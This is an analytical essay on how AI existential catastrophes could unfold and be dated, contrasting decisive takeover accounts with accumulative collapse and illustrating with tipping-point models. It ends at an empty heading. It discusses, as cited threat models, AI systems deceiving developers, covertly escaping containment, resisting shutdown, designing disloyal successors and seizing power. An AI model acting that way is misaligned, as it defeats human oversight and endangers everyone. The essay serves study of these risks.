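# Decisive and accumulative accounts of AI existential risk, and catastrophes with no single trigger

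## What an existential catastrophe is and what it would mean to date one

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, either because people die out or because they permanently lose most of what their future could have been. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one possible cause, along with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change. Writers who take the AI case seriously disagree about the form it would take. The conventional account, called decisive, describes an abrupt, large-scale event, usually with one source, such as a machine far more capable than people that escapes their control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with an accumulative account, in which smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Another possibility is gradual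 disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and their influence shrinks as their participation does, without any takeover or collapse.

The accounts also differ over whether the catastrophe would have a date. Consider two invented cases.

A company trains a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended. On a Monday it copies itself out of the company's data centre. By Thursday it runs the networks that power grids, banks and armies depend on. By Sunday no government can act without it, and people never regain control.

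In the other case, firms replace their managers with AI systems over forty years because the systems are cheaper, ministries give AI control of their budgets, parties let it write their policies, and courts let it draft their judgments. No system escapes. There are decent reasons for each step, and some steps are popular. By the end, people still vote and sit on committees, but their decisions have very little effect, and they can no longer change that.

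For most purposes, it is enough to date the catastrophe in the one-week seizure to that week. Dating the catastrophe in the forty-year decline to the full forty years is hardly adequate, because people could presumably have reversed the decline for much of that period.

### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into this discussion, applied it in *Existential Risks* (2002) to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The two definitions mean nearly the same thing. Ord doesn't mention extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" loosely enough to include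 whatever our descendants become.

Bostrom and Ord both require an existential catastrophe to be permanent, so severity alone is not enough. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as an "endurable" risk, though a horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover. Ord excludes new dark ages for the same reason. Some outcomes that would not look terrible to the people living through them would still qualify, such as a comfortable world in which humanity has irrevocably given up on further progress.

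People often confuse existential risks with existential catastrophes. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (Aird, 2020) cites a sentence in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie give each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this is odd, because any global pandemic carries at least some risk of extinction. They presumably meant a catastrophe. The distinction also affects dates, because a risk can begin and end without a catastrophe. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts this as a real existential risk at the time because the people involved could not rule it out.

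Besides extinction, Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a dystopia with no way out as existential catastrophes. Not every extinction is a catastrophe, however. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and that its replacement by equally intelligent and sentient successors need not be a loss. Extinction is easy to date because it is complete when the last person dies. A permanent loss of control has no such marker, and both of the invented cases could leave everybody alive.

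The definitions also leave open how much potential has to go. Ord counts cases in which a remote chance of recovery remains, and deliberately keeps the threshold vague, asking only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Aird would write "the vast majority" into the definition itself. For a bomb or a plague this hardly matters. For a loss that grows from slight to nearly total over forty years, it means that the definition picks out no particular year. (Greaves prefers to measure the loss in expected value, the average of how good possible futures would be, weighted by their probabilities.)

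### Three candidate dates

A catastrophe can be dated by its trigger, its point of no return, or its realization. The trigger is the event that sets the catastrophe off at a particular time, as distinct from the conditions that made it possible. The point of no return is the time after which a given set of actors, with given means, can no longer prevent the outcome. Realization is when people suffer the loss, which may be long after it became unavoidable.

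Ord begins his book with an episode that helps to separate them. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped warning depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. The submarine had no radio contact, and some of its crew had passed out in the heat and bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be aboard, refused. Firing the torpedo would have been the trigger of whatever followed. The arsenals, the blockade and the American alert level were conditions that had existed for days or years without starting a war. The point of no return would have come a little later, once no leader could call off the escalation. Most of the deaths might have come later still, because smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests for years. It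 is uncertain whether such a war would also have ended humanity's potential.

In the one-week seizure, the three dates are close together, so anyone who mixed them up would be wrong by only a few days. The system's escape on Monday is the trigger. Its misalignment is a condition and may have existed for months. The point of no return depends on whose ability to stop the system one counts. The company's engineers may have lost their chance on Monday night, while governments willing to cut the power to data centres may have had until Wednesday. One could argue for a date before the escape if no test then available would have exposed the system's aims, though people could still have declined to run the system. Realization comes by Sunday, when people have lost control.

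The forty-year decline has no obvious trigger. Candidates include the first ministry handing over its budget, in year three, say, or a law in year seventeen that let AI systems own companies, but undoing either would probably have left the trend much as it was. A point of no return is more plausible. While states still need people's taxes, labour and military service, people can strike, refuse or throw a government out, and at some stage those actions stop working. A small country might lose its ability to turn back in year fifteen, because it cannot risk falling behind its neighbours, and a coalition of the largest states only in year thirty. Realization could stretch over the whole period, or come decades afterwards if the institutions went on treating people well for a while. If people took back control in year sixty with most of their potential intact, they would have lived through a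 long bad period but suffered no permanent loss that could be dated.

None of these dates is the date on which people find out. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent. Only the inner circle knows that the rule is permanent, and a resistance movement keeps hoping. Greaves argues that, intuitively, the existential catastrophe happens at the takeover, and people who later discover the lock-in are only learning about it. She allows that one could reasonably disagree. Still, her view fits how people ordinarily talk about other losses. If a bank loses someone's savings, we say that person was ruined when the money was lost, even if they learn about it later from a letter.

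When the possible dates differ, Ord uses the point of no return. In a passage that Aird quotes, Ord says that the central worry about climate change is that present actions may all but lock in a disaster that arrives much later, and that this lock-in could "still be the time of the existential catastrophe". He applies the same rule in his estimates of risk over the next hundred years. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued for a similar choice in predictions about AI takeover.

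### Single events and slow endings

Ord also seems to rule out catastrophes like the forty-year decline. In words Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event", not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". He says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh reads this as explicitly endorsing the conventional picture, in which AI risks arrive as sudden cataclysms.

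The definition's wording suggests that an existential catastrophe is a datable event, but that reading combines two claims: that humanity's potential passes from surviving to destroyed at some moment, and that something large and abrupt destroys it at that moment. The first follows fairly directly from the definition, if one overlooks the vague threshold, but the second does not. For example, a household can become insolvent on a particular Tuesday even though it bought nothing unusual that day and no single purchase ruined it.

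Some of Ord's examples fit badly with a requirement that existential catastrophes be abrupt. He would count an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers immediately, but the parents may have locked in a terrible outcome. That decision is at least an event, though not a dramatic one. He also lists worlds that forever fail to recognise some serious form of harm, and in those cases it is hard to name any event at all. The more charitable reading is probably that an existential catastrophe has a decisive moment, which need not seem important to the people present.

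Eighteen years earlier, Bostrom had sorted existential risks into four groups, only the first of which has to be sudden. He used "posthuman" for a stage of development beyond present humanity. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never reach posthumanity. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises, then develops gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

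One of Bostrom's whimpers is a race to colonise space. The race favours whatever spends all its resources on sending out further probes, and the competition uses up resources that could have supported something better. This might take a very long time. Bostrom still thought it relevant to policy, because near-term choices may decide whether civilisation takes such a path, and the only feasible way to avoid the end may be to stop the process from starting. A whimper can therefore have a very early point of no return, even if the catastrophe itself comes much later. Even a slow catastrophe like this could have a trigger, the launch that opens the race.

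The forty-year decline resembles a whimper but isn't quite one, because it needs no posthuman civilisation. Bostrom's 2002 entries for AI were a superintelligence with badly chosen goals that wipes people out, which he listed as a bang, and one that takes over and imposes those goals, which he listed as a shriek. Aird comes closer to describing the decline. He observes that discussions of existential risk mostly concern fairly discrete events with clear beginnings, such as a nuclear war or a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI stops cooperating with people and acts against them. The collapse that follows may take years, but it starts with a recognisable disaster. Aird claims that the concept of existential risk doesn't require such a disaster. At least in theory, humanity could lose its potential slowly, or without anyone noticing.

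This seems right as a definition of what the term can cover, but it gives no reason to think such a loss is likely. The loss could be slow or unnoticed without being both. Greaves's dictatorship locks in its rule quickly and unnoticed, while a slow decline could be the subject of constant complaint. Aird cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a world going off the rails with perhaps no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" it. Christiano's remark is about recognition, so there could still be a discrete point that everyone missed.

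### How a trigger can be missing

A change has no sharp boundary when its steps are so small that none separates the time before the catastrophe from the time after. The forty-year decline is like this if people lose a few per cent of their influence each year. Better records would not help to date the catastrophe, because the change is gradual and the threshold for "destruction" is vague. It is doubtful whether such a change has a trigger.

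Causes are redundant when several are each enough to produce the outcome, or when more are present than it needs, so that removing one does not prevent it. There may well be a trigger with an exact date, but stopping it may still not help. The Cuban crisis came close to this. On the same Saturday that Arkhipov refused his consent, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. As Ord recounts, Kennedy had already agreed that the United States would answer such an attack with an immediate strike, but he changed his mind. American leaders did not know that the Soviets had more than ninety tactical nuclear weapons on the island, meant for destroying an invasion fleet. A nuclear war could have started at sea or through an attack on Cuba, and Arkhipov's refusal prevented only the first. Similarly, if five AI companies are each a few weeks from running a system like the one in the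 one-week seizure, stopping the leading company delays the seizure by only a few weeks.

Causes lie with many actors when the outcome results from what a large number of people or organisations do, and none of them does enough to bring it about alone. This differs from having several causes that are each sufficient. Each contribution may be necessary, but in practice often none is. If ten thousand firms replace their staff with AI, no one firm's decision is enough to end human influence over the economy, and probably none is needed either. An investigator with complete records could still find the last firm to automate before the point of no return and call its decision the trigger. But that firm did the same thing as the firms before it, and the date of its decision would explain almost nothing about why people lost their influence.

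## The decisive account: one source and one abrupt break

The decisive account seems to avoid all of these difficulties. It describes a sharp break with one cause, so it should be the easiest case to put a date on. Kasirzadeh states it as a hypothesis about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In her words, existential risks from superintelligence "concern the possibility of abrupt large-scale events" that either kill everyone or cause "an unrecoverable decline" in humanity's potential.

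That wording covers speed and size but doesn't limit the number of sources, and "events" is plural. She introduces both the single source and the idea that people could point to the cause when she describes the pathway from cause to catastrophe.

### The causal pathway

The pathway comes from systems analysis, the study of how a disturbance in one part of a network reaches the other parts. It starts with the creation of a misaligned superintelligence, which Kasirzadeh treats as a "single, identifiable cause". Her example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that Bostrom made popular, in which someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Two claims about advanced AI explain why this harmless-sounding goal is dangerous. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent system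 could still have a trivial aim. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals would need many of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. People might switch the system off, and their bodies contain material for more paperclips, so it has two reasons to get rid of them.

The disruption then spreads because modern infrastructure connects almost everything to the superintelligence. The system first takes control of computing resources, and the effects pass into the economy. Its control of infrastructure extends through other technical systems. When people resist, its responses spread through social and political networks. Eventually it can reach every important part of society.

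In Kasirzadeh's description of the view, nothing halts the spread because the dependencies run mostly one way. Predators that eat too many of their prey go hungry, and their numbers fall, but a superintelligence would face no such check. More computing power would make it more capable, which would help it get still more computing power, and each round would leave people with less chance to intervene.

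The argument depends most on this last step, which is also the easiest to doubt. A superintelligence in a data centre needs electricity, replacement chips and repairs. As long as people supply these, the system depends on them and they keep some hold over it. A system that understood this would have good reason to wait until robots could do the work. The final attack could still be sudden, but the takeover as a whole might take years.

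### Four claims in one word

Calling a catastrophe decisive usually implies that it is fast, has one source, is a single event, and can be identified. These properties don't have to go together. A stock market crash can be fast without having one source. If a poisoner puts a little arsenic in someone's tea every day, the death has one source, but it is slow and no single dose causes it.

Two recent works help test how far the four claims hold even among people who expect an AI takeover. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research. It has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using a misaligned system, Agent-4, whose successors eventually kill almost everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as one of many possible futures. They have since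 added that 2027 was their most likely year for AI to match people in general ability, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built by anyone with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable that secretly escapes from the company that made it. They are confident about the outcome but don't offer the story as a prediction of how it would happen.

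The two stories only partly match the decisive account's picture of a fast catastrophe. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, most people die within hours after the AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030. But Agent-4 is already misaligned in September 2027, and in the years between, AI systems gain the trust of officials, take over a growing share of the economy and build a robot workforce. Sable also escapes long before it is at its most capable. It works covertly and releases an engineered disease, and it becomes vastly more intelligent only after the survivors have come to rely on AI for treatment and labour. Both stories are fast compared with most of history, but both include the delay one would expect from a system that still needs people.

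The claim about one source is even weaker. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an earlier OpenBrain model in February 2027, and by that summer the leading Chinese company is only about two months behind. Its AI is also misaligned, and the American and Chinese systems make a deal at humanity's expense. The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which opens with a four-way race instead of a dominant company. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires only one superintelligence, but the "anyone" in their title allows for several companies that could build it.

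In the race ending, Ord's "single decisive event" could be either the killing or the earlier loss of control. By the time the weapons are used, no government can remove the AI from power, so humanity has arguably already lost its potential. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to a single event in their general argument than in their story. They distinguish the time before an AI is able to defeat humanity, when people can correct their mistakes, from the time after, when the first serious mistake is final. The change from one to the other happens only once, but it is a point of no return that could pass without any visible event.

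Readers of either story can easily identify the cause, but the people in the stories have much more trouble. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, tells fewer lies as training goes on, but the team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Sable's makers don't notice that it has escaped. The cause is identifiable in the sense that a survivor with complete records could find it afterwards.

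### Choosing a trigger for a takeover

The training of Agent-4 is one candidate for the trigger of the race ending, because it produced the dangerous aims and explains much of what follows. But a trained model does no harm if nobody runs it, so Agent-4's misalignment looks more like a condition than a trigger.

The deployment is another candidate. In the autumn of 2027, after evidence of Agent-4's misalignment comes out, a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to keep using it. The two endings split at this decision, and in the "slowdown" ending the committee restricts Agent-4 and people survive. The deployment is therefore a strong candidate if the purpose of finding a trigger is to find something people could have stopped. It is a weaker candidate for the start of an attack, since the committee members who vote to continue aren't attacking anyone.

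If the break is instead taken to be the first hostile act, more than one event could qualify. Late in 2027, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. The release of the weapons in 2030 is the first act that everyone would recognise as an attack, and it sets off the deaths. Preventing that release would probably have achieved little, because the AI controlled the factories, the armies and the people's sources of advice, and could have tried again.

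Which date to choose depends on the purpose. Someone writing safety rules for AI companies would probably care about the training or the deployment, and someone explaining how so many people died on one day would start with the weapons. The dates are still fairly close together, with training, deployment and the design of the disloyal successor falling within a few months of one another and the weapons following less than three years later.

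### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

The timetable in *AI 2027* depends on AI systems making AI research much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence about this from inside a leading company. METR evaluates AI systems independently, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR's investigators access to internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result is that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

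The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The investigators tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and they are confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the speed-up. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

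Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling implies a much larger change in the work of researchers. (She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capabilities grow through more training compute and through methods that use compute better. If AI is improving only the methods, they have to advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to finding better methods, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a gain of two to three times requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

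Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), several of whom also wrote the 2025 scenario, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. This puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

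All this supports one part of the claim that a catastrophe would be fast. If the acceleration compounds, companies may have only months between building a system they can control and building one they can't. The evidence doesn't show how long the second system would take to gain control, which also depends on factories, armies and people's willingness to put it in charge of things. A company could do a decade's worth of research in a year, and the result could still be a gradual loss of human influence, though perhaps a quicker one.

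The estimate also does not show that there would be one source or one event, because METR examined only one company. If only that company sped up, its lead would grow and a single dominant system would become more likely, but if its rivals sped up as much, several such systems could appear within weeks of each other.

### Survival stories and what they leave out

Forecasts of speed don't give a probability of catastrophe. One way to estimate that probability is to list the ways people might survive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, which can happen in four ways.

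- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Recent progress, and the talent and money behind it, count against this.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the relevant research. The whole world would have to agree, although each country and company has reasons to carry on.
- In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Competition for resources and human plans to control AI make conflict likely.
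- In oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals. The more powerful the systems, the more reliable the safeguards must be.

Cappelen and colleagues compare these layers to four slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. For example, if each layer has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is about 6%. Dismissing the risk therefore requires high confidence in at least some of the layers.

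Their "destruction" covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so great that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They set aside how it would happen, but mention gradual economic disempowerment as one possible means. On the face of it, the model doesn't assume a decisive catastrophe.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. Her example of a decisive risk is nuclear war, because a few people have central control of the weapons. A financial crisis is accumulative, because no single bank causes it and the danger lies in connections between banks that have become fragile. If AI risk is like this, a technical plateau doesn't make people safe, because systems limited by the plateau could still do the damage if enough institutions used them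 without suitable safeguards.

Her objection also applies to the cultural plateau. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh replies that a connected system may absorb shocks until it is close to a tipping point. Banks that ran short of cash before the financial crisis could borrow from other banks, so their difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules. A society weakened by AI might likewise have no accident that serves as a useful warning.

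In December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues answered that their model can in principle include both kinds of risk, because it covers thousands of years into the future. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, this would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems would have been powerful enough to cause the extinction. They also point out that AI systems might accumulate power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once, which is roughly what happens in the race ending.

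The reply keeps the taxonomy consistent, but it makes survival through a technical plateau harder. Progress would have to stop at a level where AI could not ruin humanity even over centuries, and AI may already have passed that level. Any estimate that assumed progress could safely stop at a higher level would need to change. Oversight fits even less well, because it means finding and disabling systems that aim to destroy humanity, and an accumulative catastrophe may involve no such system. Vredenburgh seems right that the taxonomy suits decisive risks better.

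They also disagree about when to act. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, people should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that each decision to develop or deploy another system may add too little risk to count, even when the decisions together add a great deal. Cappelen and colleagues accept that politics works this way. But they think that in an ideal case the rising risk must pass the permitted level at some time, and that people should also count how each year's development makes the next year's harder to prevent. They call the moment the risk passes that level a "trigger point". This is a trigger for a ban, and it could have a date even if the catastrophe had no trigger.

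## The accumulative account: weakened systems and a final shock

Unlike the forty-year decline, the accumulative catastrophe has a trigger. In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience is the size of shock that a system can absorb and still recover. A historian with good records could date the triggering event, but the event would matter mainly because society was already weak. Twenty years earlier, society might have recovered quickly from the same event.

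### How the damage builds up

The disturbances begin with many AI systems, each causing problems that are minor or local at first. Some systems might produce fake recordings, others trade shares, and others replace office workers. Their effects spread only along certain routes, because each kind of system affects only some parts of society, whereas the superintelligence in the decisive account affects all of them. The recordings damage news and elections, the trading systems make markets more volatile, and the job losses reduce tax revenue.

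The problems then make one another worse. If share prices fall sharply and the finance minister goes on television to say that the banks are sound, people who have seen many fake videos of ministers may take their money out anyway.

Finally, society gets worse at correcting itself. Elections, courts, newspapers and central banks help a country notice and repair its mistakes, but the earlier problems have damaged these too. Kasirzadeh thinks that each new disruption is then more likely to add to the instability than to lead to a repair. The argument depends heavily on this step, because without it these harms would be no different from the long series of harms that countries have put up with for centuries.

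There is some support for the idea that AI can wear down resilience. *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports interviews about AI's environmental risks. In one, a specialist in food and water security warned that farmers who rely too heavily on any one technique become less resilient, because resilience comes from a variety of crops and tools. AI that optimises for short-term efficiency tends to remove that variety, along with spare capacity. This is expert opinion about a plausible mechanism. It doesn't measure how much resilience any society has lost, and it isn't clear what unit such a measure would use.

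### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the pathway with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. The scenario is called "the perfect storm MISTER", and the letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, AI-made propaganda is tailored to each person, and reasoned public debate has become almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices such as fridges and mirrors and join them into networks that attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, AI systems single people out for scrutiny with little accountability, and people censor themselves. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, the richest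 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the global economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

Civilisation has not yet collapsed at this stage. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, the already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Order is harder to restore because people stopped believing official statements years ago, and failures in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

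Kasirzadeh calls the attack on the grids "the tipping point", which is an odd choice for her purposes. Elsewhere in the paper she says that a "modest perturbation" could start the collapse once systems are fragile enough, but a simultaneous attack on three continents is a large shock. It would probably kill a great many people even in a society with healthy courts and full employment, so the trigger accounts for much of the harm in this story. A story that ended with something that happens every few years, such as a bank failure or a disputed election, would illustrate the hypothesis better.

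The attack is the culmination of a series of attacks on infrastructure by networks of hijacked devices, each slightly more skilled than the last. It can be traced back to insecure devices that nobody fixed for years.

### How small the last push can be

A standard model of tipping shows how a final event can be real and still explain very little. It has one equation:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of society, where higher values are better, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The number r stands for background conditions and falls as stress accumulates. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) uses the same equation for natural systems that can flip from one state to another. Nobody has fitted the equation to a society or knows how to measure x, so what follows is an illustration.

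When r is zero, society can settle at x = 1, the good state, or at x = −1, the bad one. The boundary between them is at x = 0. Society returns to the good state after a shock that leaves x above 0, but a shock that pushes x below 0 sends it to the bad state, where it stays. The smallest shock that can push society out of the good state is therefore 1.0, a distance that *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) calls the "minimal critical shock". As r falls, the good state and the boundary move towards each other.

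| r | Smallest push that topples the good state | Smallest push that restores it from the bad state | Speed of recovery from a tiny disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.3 | 0.45 | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.11 | 1.68 | 0.19 |
| below about −0.385 | none needed | no push is enough | no good state left |

Resilience falls faster as stress approaches the threshold. The shock needed to tip the system halves only after stress has covered almost three-quarters of the distance, then falls to zero over the rest. A society like this could look fairly robust until late in the process.

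Suppose that r starts at zero and falls by 0.01 a year, and that society settles within months of any small change. In year 10, it would take a shock of 0.84 to push society out of the good state, so a shock of 0.2 does no lasting damage. By year 35 the threshold has fallen to 0.29, and society still survives a shock of 0.2. By year 37 the threshold is 0.19, and the same shock pushes society out of the good state.

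This collapse has a trigger with an exact date, which explains why it came in year 37 and not somewhat later. But the same shock had come twice before and done no lasting harm, so it doesn't explain why there was a collapse at all. Preventing the final shock would have helped only if people had used the extra time to relieve the stress. Otherwise the good state would have disappeared about eighteen months later, even without a shock.

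A decisive catastrophe fits the same model. A push of more than 1.0 would topple society in year 0, when there is no accumulated stress, and would explain almost all of the collapse. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026), a review of tipping research, gives the impact of a large object from space about 65 million years ago as an example of tipping by a single shock. Existing conditions on Earth presumably contributed little to that catastrophe. The two kinds of catastrophe are therefore ends of a scale, at least in this model, and a shock of 0.7 in year 20 would be hard to classify as either.

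Shocks can tip physical systems as well as mathematical models. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026) describes the first laboratory demonstration, which used a Rijke tube, a pipe containing a heated metal grid that can make the air inside it oscillate. When the experimenters abruptly raised the voltage to the grid, the quiet tube began to oscillate and kept going. Whether it tipped depended on the size of the jump and the temperature of the grid, so an explanation of the oscillation has to include both.

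Hastings and colleagues point out that a series of shocks, each too small to tip a system alone, can also tip it if they arrive faster than the system recovers. In the model at r = −0.3, two pushes of 0.3 in quick succession would be enough. The second push would come just before the collapse, but it would be arbitrary to call it the trigger and the first a background condition, because both are the same size.

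### Other ways to tip

A system can tip without a large final shock. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by crossing a threshold, by random disturbances, and by change that is too fast. Someone trying to date the tipping would have to look for something different in each case.

When slow change carries conditions past a threshold, the old state stops existing. In the model, this happens when r falls below about −0.385. Nothing noticeable has to happen on the day of the crossing, although one could date the collapse to it. The last bit of stress is like the bits before it and has its effect only because they came first.

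Random disturbances can tip a system even when background conditions are constant. The system usually recovers, but eventually an unlucky run of disturbances carries it over the boundary. That run can be dated, but the collapse is explained by how low the barrier between the two states had become, because the average wait for a collapse grows exponentially with the barrier's height. In the model, the barrier is about ten times lower at r = −0.3 than at r = 0. Depending on how strong the disturbances are, this could shorten the average wait by a factor of thousands. A collapse that was once unlikely would then be expected fairly soon, though nobody could predict the year. It might also be temporary, because the good state still exists and further disturbances could in principle carry the system back to it.

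Change that comes too fast can tip a system that would have coped with the same change at a slower pace, even if conditions never pass the threshold. Ritchie et al. (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, discuss this possibility for societies as well as for nature. The simple equation above can't produce this kind of tipping, because a fall in r that stops short of −0.385 never leaves society on the wrong side of the boundary, however quickly it happens. That limitation matters if AI is the source of the stress. In the 2040 scenario, automation moves too quickly for workers to find other occupations, and METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before is also about speed. It would be natural to date such a collapse to a period of excessively fast change, perhaps five or ten years long, in which no single event has to stand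 out.

Hastings and colleagues add another mechanism, in which a system can seem stable for a long time and then shift abruptly, with no shock and no recent change in conditions. If a change did cause the shift, it may have happened long before. Investigators who searched only the months before such a collapse would find nothing relevant, or would blame something irrelevant.

The order of events can also mislead about whether one part of a system tipped another. During the Arab Spring of 2010 and 2011, mass protests spread across a dozen countries, sometimes skipping one. The first uprising may have triggered the others in a chain reaction. However, Hastings and colleagues note that some of these countries had only weak links to the rest, and that a wider pressure, such as rising food prices across the region, arguably set off the protests there. If rising prices were pushing every country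 towards unrest, the first uprising was only the earliest effect of that pressure. We can't tell which explanation is right from the dates of the protests alone.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

It is tempting to treat the crossing of a threshold as the point of no return. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, show that the two can come apart. A system that has passed its threshold takes time to collapse, and it can recover if conditions improve soon enough. For conditions that change slowly, they derive a simple rule. The system escapes if

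d × R × t² ≤ 16, approximately,

where R is the furthest that conditions go past the threshold, t is the time they spend beyond it, and d is a number that depends on how the system behaves near the threshold. Because the time is squared, an overshoot that lasts twice as long has to be four times smaller.

One test of the rule uses a model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the monsoon shuts down if the planet reflects too much sunlight over the subcontinent. The reflected share is now about 0.47, and the threshold is about 0.53. The monsoon recovered in two simulations where the share exceeded the threshold by 0.01 and 0.02. It shut down when the share exceeded the threshold by 0.03 and stayed above it slightly longer.

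If one unit of time in the model of society stands for a month, the rule allows r to go 0.01 past the threshold for about fifteen months. If r went 0.04 past it, society would have between seven and eight months. The point of no return therefore comes after the crossing, and its date depends on how quickly people can reduce the stress. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) likewise describes points of no return that depend on both the level of stress and the speed of change. According to Hastings and colleagues, fairly quick action could still rescue a coral reef that has already tipped, meaning one that would end up degraded if conditions stayed as they are.

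People can use this leeway only if they know they have crossed the threshold. It also shrinks when systems depend on one another. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, studied pairs in which a slow system affects a faster one, such as the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon rainforest. In their introductory examples, the fast system never crossed its threshold when the connection was weak, crossed it but recovered when the connection was stronger, and crossed it without recovering when the connection was stronger still. Kasirzadeh describes the economy, politics and the armed forces as densely connected. If she is right, people might have less time to reverse a dangerous trend than a study of any one of these would suggest.

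### Stress, trigger and crisis

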